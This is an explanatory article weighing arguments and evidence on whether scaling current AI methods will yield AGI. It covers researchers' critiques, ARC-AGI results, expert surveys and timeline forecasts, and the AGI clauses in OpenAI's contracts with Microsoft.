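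Sutskever accepts the objection that evolution prepared people to learn quickly when it comes to vision and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from few examples, so he concludes that people have a better learning method. He says he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess his alternative, although the human brain does suggest that one exists. He also says that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would complicate his argument.

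Results on open mathematics problems in 2026 have weakened part of this argument, because a student who had only memorised techniques would not be expected to settle them. But Epoch AI still found a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work when it graded models on its own tasks. Amodei expects a broader range of reinforcement learning tasks to solve the problem, but nobody has published an experiment that establishes whether breadth is enough.

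Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, between 2030 and 2045. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is trying to develop one, and he argued that it needed less compute than its rivals because they spend so much of theirs on serving customers. It still wants advanced hardware, and in July 2026 it got access to Nvidia's newest platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that the company's first product might be near. If that product is a language model, Sutskever's alternative may be closer to his rivals' approach than the phrase "age of research" implies.

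### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel splits the problem into sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from each example, and continual learning, which goes on after training has ended. By one common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so Llama 3, with its 15 trillion tokens, trained on more than 100,000 times as much language. A new employee keeps learning a firm's habits from corrections and from watching colleagues, without anyone writing a scoring program for each lesson, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once the lab releases it.

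In a June 2025 essay, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, each of whom gets one try before being replaced by another who has only written notes to go on. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes are. In December 2025 he pointed out that labs were paying for training tasks that taught models to use spreadsheets and web browsers. He argued that this spending would be largely wasted if models were about to learn such things on the job, and that if they weren't, AGI was not close. The dilemma is probably too strict, because a lab that expects models to learn on the job in three years still has customers to satisfy until then.

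Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case to Patel in October 2025 and estimated that AGI was about a decade away. He compared the knowledge in a model's parameters to a hazy memory of something read long ago, and the text in its context window to working memory. People seem to move the day's experience from working memory into long-term memory, perhaps during sleep, and models have no equivalent process. He also harshly criticized reinforcement learning because it gives a long attempt a single score and applies that score to every step, including the bad steps in a successful attempt.

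His opinion of the tools changed within months. In January 2026 he wrote that between November and December he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand to having agents write about 80% of it. This shows how useful a system without continual learning can become, though it doesn't contradict his argument about memory.

The labs mainly reply that a model can learn a lot without changing its parameters. Amodei told Patel that a context of a million tokens (the text a model can consider at once) holds days or weeks of what a person would learn on the job, and that longer contexts were an engineering problem. He said Anthropic was also working on continual learning but might not need it. Agents now keep notes, save scripts and search their own records, which works well for tasks lasting hours. It is harder to match an employee in their sixth month, when much of what they know is judgement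 they could not write down. Patel's objection is therefore much weaker for single projects but only slightly weaker for whole jobs.

### Imitation and experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models were a dead end. He argued that they learn what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it does something and can correct its predictions from the results. A model trained on text has no goal in the world and gets no such correction, so Sutton doubts that it has a sound basis for further learning. Patel's summary on Podfriend is that no amount of scaling would enable a model to learn on the job. That would take a new architecture, and an agent built on it would not need a separate training phase.

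The best evidence for Sutton's view comes from the board game Go. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had started by imitating human games. The next year AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and beat that version 100 games to none, so the human examples were not needed and may have held the earlier program back. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games, and nobody can simulate a law firm that way. An agent that started from nothing in a law firm would make a very large number of mistakes before it did anything worth rewarding.

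Patel answered Sutton in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, describing imitation as reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, in which "the episode is a token long". The model guesses the next token and is rewarded if its guess matches the text. On this view, imitation and reinforcement learning differ in degree, and the useful question is whether imitation helps a model learn from real results later. Reasoning models suggest that it does, because they needed good pretrained models to start from. Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation.

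By 2026 the leading models could no longer accurately be called imitators, because so much of their training consisted of attempting tasks and being scored on the results. Sutton's point about learning after release still applies to them. Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors "based on Richard's vision". If Patel is right, Sutton's account will be correct for the technology that follows AGI, and the labs Sutton criticises will probably own that technology.

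### Compounding errors and world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has two main arguments. One is about how models write, and it rests on the same assumption as Sinha and colleagues' simple model of long tasks, that one mistake ruins everything. If each token has a probability e of being that mistake, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

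P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that long answers were bound to fail and that more training could not fix this.

Of the arguments discussed here, this one has held up worst. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions have not held up. Reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens and reach the right answer. To succeed 90% of the time over 10,000 tokens under LeCun's formula, a model would need an error rate of about 0.001% per token. More likely, many errors do no lasting harm, because the model goes back and corrects them or because there are many good ways to continue. Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes lead to more mistakes, which fits LeCun's account, but this did not hold for models that reasoned first.

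LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. Llama 3's training text, at about four bytes per token, comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes. By these figures the child has received more data than the model, which is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's claim that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data. But much of what the eye takes in is repetitive, and children born blind grow up to reason well, so the number of bytes can't be the whole explanation.

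LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model, a part that predicts what will happen after each possible action so that the system can plan. His design, called JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. It doesn't try to predict every pixel of a video, which is hopeless because many details, such as the movement of leaves, are unpredictable and don't matter. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place unfamiliar objects in a new laboratory, with success rates of roughly 65% to 80%. This result is impressive for so little robot data and shows that LeCun's method can work, but it doesn't rule out that language models could learn the same things.

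LeCun acted on his view by leaving Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company that builds such models. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kelly and colleagues found that leading models made visual mistakes that longer reasoning hardly reduced, as LeCun would predict. But language models have learned to build working models of unfamiliar environments, and the best evidence for this comes from a test designed by another critic.

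### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, argued in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy. GPT-4o scored about 5%, and in 2024 Chollet told Patel that language models were an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and he called it a genuine breakthrough. In 2025 he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five.

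ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People could solve every game, but the best models scored below 1% at launch. By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly perfect results with one kind of supporting software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores of three other models.

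| Model | Standard software | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses it when it gets too long. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, correctly attributes the gap between Astra's scores to this software, but the title overstates the case. The adapter gives the model access to its own earlier thinking, and both features are general settings that OpenAI sells to developers. They had already tripled an earlier model's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Much of what looked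 like an inability to reason was apparently forgetting, which is good evidence that memory matters and that software can supply it over the length of a game.

Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On these games, Astra seems to meet the efficiency part of that definition. But the comparison counts only moves within a game, not the enormous amount of training that came before. The best run also cost about $19,000.

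Smaller systems have improved too. In the foundation's 2026 contest, where entries run offline on limited hardware, the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top entries, which uses an open Chinese language model with 176 billion parameters. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tries short batches of actions to test its guesses about the rules. It then writes the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any useful scripts to files it can read later. The model's parameters don't change during a game. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, and Frieder, who developed it, credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. Like the labs' own record, this evidence supports the middle version of the scaling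 claim better than the strong one.

AI systems took about five years to beat the first ARC test and about six months to beat the third. ARC Prize plans a fourth for early 2027, to test whether AI can invent new ideas rather than apply known ones. Adding a new test fits Chollet's long-held view that AGI will have arrived when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, though some people will call it moving the goalposts. The new test will capture the gap between people and AI that he set out to measure only if ordinary people find it easy.

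### Reliability and symbols

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on inputs similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on less similar ones. He proposes combining them with symbols, meaning the explicit rules and variables used in algebra and ordinary programs. A program with a rule for addition can add any two numbers, while a network that learned addition from examples may not be able to.

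In 2025 Gary Marcus emphasized "The Illusion of Thinking", a paper by Apple researchers who tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The models did well with a few discs but failed with more, even though the same simple rule solves every size. Critics replied that the models had to write out every move, at least 1,023 for ten discs, and could easily have written a program to do it. Marcus could fairly answer that a program is a symbolic tool, so the critics concede part of his point.

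Marcus has since become more impressed. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model "pretty impressive" and this behaviour "extraordinarily vindicating". The behaviour does support his view that symbols are valuable, but whether it supports his view of how to build AI depends on where the symbols came from. He was right about the method too if OpenAI designed them in, but if the model learned to use them in training because doing so earned rewards, then scaling produced what he said it lacked. OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell, as Marcus himself complains.

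A small experiment supports combining neural and symbolic methods. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24%, it scored almost 32%. The best 2026 entries, built around large language models, did far better, so the symbolic part can be useful without being essential.

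Marcus's remaining objection is about reliability. He calls the robustness of Astra's world models the key question and expects "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also points to a bet he made with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI will manage eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had done any of them. One task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and AI looks close to doing that after this year's results in mathematics.

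### Checkable and open-ended work

Many sceptics now share Marcus's expectation that models will do best where a machine can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. The likely cause is that reinforcement learning requires a score, which a computer can't easily produce for a business strategy or a research agenda. In their first test, they asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

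One set of rejections shows that the agents fell short, but not that the gap is growing. Testing that requires repeating the same test on newer models, which the researchers plan to do. METR's November results on judgement and coding also suggest a growing gap, but agents may be improving at open-ended work too, just later.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) replies that a lab can pay people to record themselves doing any task and train on the recordings. Theahura thinks the burden of proof now lies with the sceptics, because so many predictions about what AI can't do have failed. That seems fair in general. Recordings should work well for jobs that many people do in much the same way, but they will probably help less with choosing a research question, because each choice is different and it can take years to find out whether a choice was good.

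Kapoor and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on any weakness in the models. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects. For example, an AI system might find promising drugs very fast, while clinical trials still take years. Two of them had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform society through gradual adoption, as electricity and the internet did. The newer article gives more weight to the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and treats slow institutions as something to reform rather than as a reason to stop worrying.

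This view is compatible with the scaling claim. If AGI is defined by what a system can do, it could arrive on the labs' schedule and still take many years to change how hospitals, courts and banks work. A lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments could then be right about the technology and still run out of money while its customers reorganised.

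## What surveys and forecasts show

Reports that most AI researchers reject the scaling claim usually rely on one survey. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted it for a study of the field that began in summer 2024 and was published in March 2025. Among respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with Altman's and Amodei's predictions, which it said help justify the enormous spending on computing hardware.

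### The AAAI survey

The survey had 475 respondents in total (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% probably doesn't describe all 475. About 55% chose the questions on reasoning and 31% chose those on robots and other embodied systems. If the share who chose the AGI questions was between those two, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. Random error would then be about five to seven percentage points either way, too small to put the majority in doubt.

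The mix of people who chose to answer is a bigger problem. AAAI's members include many people who work on symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit rules and logic that Gary Marcus defends. In the reasoning section, 62% of respondents thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that the vast majority also doubted that neural networks alone could match human intelligence. Language models have since settled open problems in mathematics, so the 62% figure looks dated, though the software that checks their proofs is symbolic.

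The question was also vague. "Current approaches" covers more than chatbots, and OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only in September 2024, so some respondents may have been thinking of larger pretraining runs and others of everything the labs were doing. "Unlikely" could mean a 40% chance or a 2% chance. The question also had no time frame, so someone who expected the missing idea within a year would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in the next century. The result is decent evidence that academics rejected the strong version of the scaling claim in early 2025, but it is little evidence about the middle version and none about the weak one, in which AI helps to find whatever is missing.

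No later survey seems to have repeated the question. In November 2026 a Stanford panel concluded that scaling was hitting limits (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*), but that is the judgement of a small group. A survey of AI researchers published the same month found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This suggests that many of them take fast progress seriously, though some may want a slowdown because of the harm AI already does.

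### When experts expect AGI

Surveys about when AGI will arrive are larger and go back further. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The research group AI Impacts has since run a series of much bigger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, which was done before ChatGPT came out.

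These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts also asked about the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation. The median date for this was about 69 years later than the date for every task, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this gap as an example of framing effects. It also warns that people who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to answer such surveys.

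Analysing the survey answers adds more uncertainty. Each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Analysts must then fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves, and both steps call for judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* For example, if five experts expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2050, 2090 and 2150, their median is 2050 but their mean is 2071.

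The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same group of people, a panel known as LEAP. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. In spring 2026 the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is close to DeepMind's "Expert" level but adds a price limit.

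The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The median expert thought that 80% likely. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date for even odds is probably in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from different questions don't multiply exactly. Superforecasters also put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, and their median date under the same assumption was 2047.

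| Respondents | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most jobs, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | about 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 90th-percentile professional in non-physical work | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

For more than a decade, surveyed experts have often predicted that AGI will arrive around the middle of the century. They could still have taken progress in AI into account, because later surveys generally set a higher standard for AGI, and because 2050 was 37 years away in 2013 but only 24 in 2026.

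The medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. A quarter of the conditional probability in the 2026 forecast falls before 2039, and another quarter after 2065. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of forecasts still fell far short of lab leaders' predictions.

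For some questions, panelists predict what other panelists will say, and the results are easy to misread. An early version of the report gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The institute corrected this after a critic objected, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who thinks the scenario almost impossible, but knows that a quarter of the panel are enthusiasts, could honestly answer 25%. Similarly, for the AGI question, panelists predict when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the date includes the time it takes to persuade them.

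### Short timelines without faith in scaling

A person can forecast AGI in 2030 without expecting it to come from scaling up chatbots. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2028. He gave much the same odds in 2023, and later called the milestone "minimal AGI", meaning a system that can do the mental work people typically can. Large language models didn't exist in 2011, so his original forecast can't have depended on scaling them up. His DeepMind colleague Demis Hassabis also expects AGI fairly soon, but thinks it will take another breakthrough or two.

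Conversely, someone could accept the scaling claim but expect AGI to take decades. They might believe that present methods would reach AGI with a million times more compute, but that nobody will pay for that much before 2060. Such a person would be unlikely to invest in a lab raising money this year.

The panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, about twenty years before the median date for AGI. Most of the experts must therefore think AGI requires much more, such as the ability to do other occupations, messier work or lower costs. A steep rise in time horizons on METR's chart would not be enough to convince them that AGI is near.

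### The AI Futures Project's forecast

A 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project relies on the weak version of the scaling claim. This small research group wrote "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

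Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of reaching the research milestone before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. METR's central measurement was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, and it attributed about 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Their August model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

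They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
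| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The full model simulates many futures under different assumptions, including how fast research speeds up as AI automates it. The forecasters kept the runs in which AI multiplied progress by about 1.7 in November 2026 and checked when they reached the milestone. When the forecasters also required a multiplier of only 1.2 in May, the milestone came later.

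The agreement between the methods is less reassuring because several use the same company's data and METR's estimate affects most of them. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same calculation gives AI a multiplier of only about 1.24, which leaves little case for a sudden revision.

Filtering also assumes that the model's fastest runs were right, but when something happens that was very unlikely under the model, the model itself may be wrong instead. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with their model and reached no firm conclusion. They had published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they said there might be errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the overall result.

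The weakest assumption is probably the one about research taste. In a typical surviving run of the full model, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. The direct evidence is much less favourable, since models did poorly at judging safety proposals in the TASTE experiment and at designing useful evaluations for METR. If taste improves more slowly than coding, the date could be years later, even if METR was exactly right about the current speed-up.

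The group had already changed its methods once. Its original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any does. They added two more ways to estimate when it will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the labs' revenue. For the first, they subtract one from the speed-up and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if AI makes programmers twice as fast today and the remainder doubles every six months, AI will make them 17 times as fast in two years. The group preferred this method to time horizons, but it depends on knowing today's speed-up, which is hard to measure.

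Kokotajlo's own forecasts have changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs his median as about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022. His forecasts have also moved later at times. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median for the coding milestone alone from late 2029, where it stood at the start of 2026, to mid-2028. It is good practice to update a forecast on new evidence, but changes this large suggest that the November dates could easily move again.

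### Whose forecasts have done best

In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030. In October 2026, he scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, but only slightly.

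| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
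| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own predictions for the first two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The mathematics result is the most embarrassing for experts, because it came less than two years after they answered and about 28 years earlier than they predicted. Todd gave it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He partly blames a reasonable assumption. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

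Todd chose which forecasts to score, and his conclusion makes his own 2025 article look better. Scoring forecasts for the end of 2026 before the year is over is also more likely to find ones that were too slow, because a forecast is proved too slow as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but can't be proved too fast until the year ends. The misses aren't independent either, because one unexpectedly good period for mathematics and coding accounts for several of them. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

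"AI 2027", by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. Todd's estimate is 70% to 90%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

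These surveys and forecasts don't establish which AGI date is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted 2025's results about equally well, and the second group's slight advantage was not statistically significant. People who expect the same test scores next year can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they have different views of what those scores lead to.

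### Financial interest

Lab leaders have an incentive to predict that AGI will arrive soon, because it helps them raise money and attract staff. They may still believe it, since it is easy to find an argument convincing when your company depends on it, and investors give more money to the most confident founders.

Lab insiders' financial stake and their belief that AGI is close are correlated partly because people who already held that belief had a strong reason to start or join a lab, and then acquired shares in it. Their stake therefore can't fully explain their belief. They also see unreleased models and internal experiments that superforecasters don't. Todd's scoring suggests that this knowledge helped accuracy more than neutrality did over those 18 months, since the people with the most to gain made smaller errors than those with almost nothing at stake.

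Sceptics have interests too. LeCun and Sutskever run companies that depend on finding a better method than their rivals', and an academic who has spent a career on symbolic AI has reason to hope that neural networks fall short. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and a forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027 makes that case more urgent. These interests are a reason to check their calculations, but don't refute them. The November forecast depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, and that would be equally true if the forecasters had no opinion about a pause.

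A known bias is also easier to correct. Todd suggests that when company leaders predicted something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Applying the same ratio to Amodei's January 2026 estimate that powerful AI could be one to two years away gives a range of one to six years. Nobody knows whether a correction based mostly on short-term predictions works for AGI.

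## AGI as a term in investment contracts

The contract terms investors accept are in some ways better evidence of their beliefs about AGI than anything they say in public, because a company that agrees to give up a right when AGI arrives can lose billions, while a lab leader loses little by forecasting AGI too early. Several of OpenAI's contracts refer to AGI. Many of the documents became public in spring 2026, when Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, took the company and its investor Microsoft to trial, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

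### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In August 2017 one of its systems beat an elite human player at a video game. Ilya Sutskever testified that the founders then concluded further progress would "need a big computer", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). That month he and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, hoped to raise well over $100 million, because they thought a data centre alone might cost that much. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the emails that followed. Before OpenAI had a product, the founders discussed a for-profit company in which Elon Musk would hold 51% of the shares. The talks failed, partly because Brockman and Sutskever feared that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

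Estimates of how much money OpenAI needed rose quickly. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote that it was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete seriously with Google. That December, Musk told Altman, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for a new for-profit partnership that August. A purple box at the top warned investors that they could lose everything and advised them to treat the investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could be sure how much money would matter "in a post-AGI world". The partnership would put its duty to its mission before profit, and might never make a profit. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, nevertheless called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". Altman wrote that he would probably take no shares, but might want some if OpenAI turned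 out to be building something valuable that wasn't AGI.

The partnership OpenAI announced in March 2019 capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their money, which was 100 times for those in the first round. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that he had expected a limit on profits and had expected the for-profit company to cease to exist once someone had "figured out" AGI.

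A cap of this kind costs an investor nothing unless the company does extraordinarily well. Investors who expected AGI to create trillions of dollars in value were giving up most of it, so the capped-profit structure was a better deal for those who doubted that AGI would do so and expected OpenAI to become a good software business.

Microsoft's cap is the best documented. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). A January 2023 memo to its board gave a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion total. California Insider reports that the target would also rise with inflation and by another 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. At 20% a year, $92 billion doubles in less than four years and reaches about $570 billion in ten. The cap would still have limited Microsoft's return if OpenAI had paid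 quickly, but less so the longer OpenAI took. When Musk's lawyer suggested that the terms were good, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the lawyer should also have written down "zero" and "negative" as possible outcomes.

### Microsoft's AGI clause

Microsoft's 2019 contract had a second limit, which depended on AGI. Nadella testified that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in any technology OpenAI developed after AGI. OpenAI said at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", as the software developer Simon Willison notes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract, which became a trial exhibit, defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's board would decide when a system met that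 definition.

These terms let OpenAI end Microsoft's access by declaring that it had achieved AGI. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this risk in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. If so, Microsoft accepted the clause thinking it would probably never matter, and its initial $1 billion investment was not a bet on the scaling claim.

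The companies changed the terms several times.

| Agreement | How the parties would know that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board declares it | Rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported | The system can also earn early investors about $100 billion | Rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and access to confidential research methods |
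| April 2026 | AGI no longer affects the disclosed terms | Nothing disclosed |

The $100 billion definition of AGI comes from the 2023 version. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarizes a report in The Information, reports that the companies kept the idea of outperforming people at most valuable work and added a financial test. A system would count as AGI only if it could generate the maximum profits to which early investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Microsoft's $92 billion target presumably made up most of that sum.

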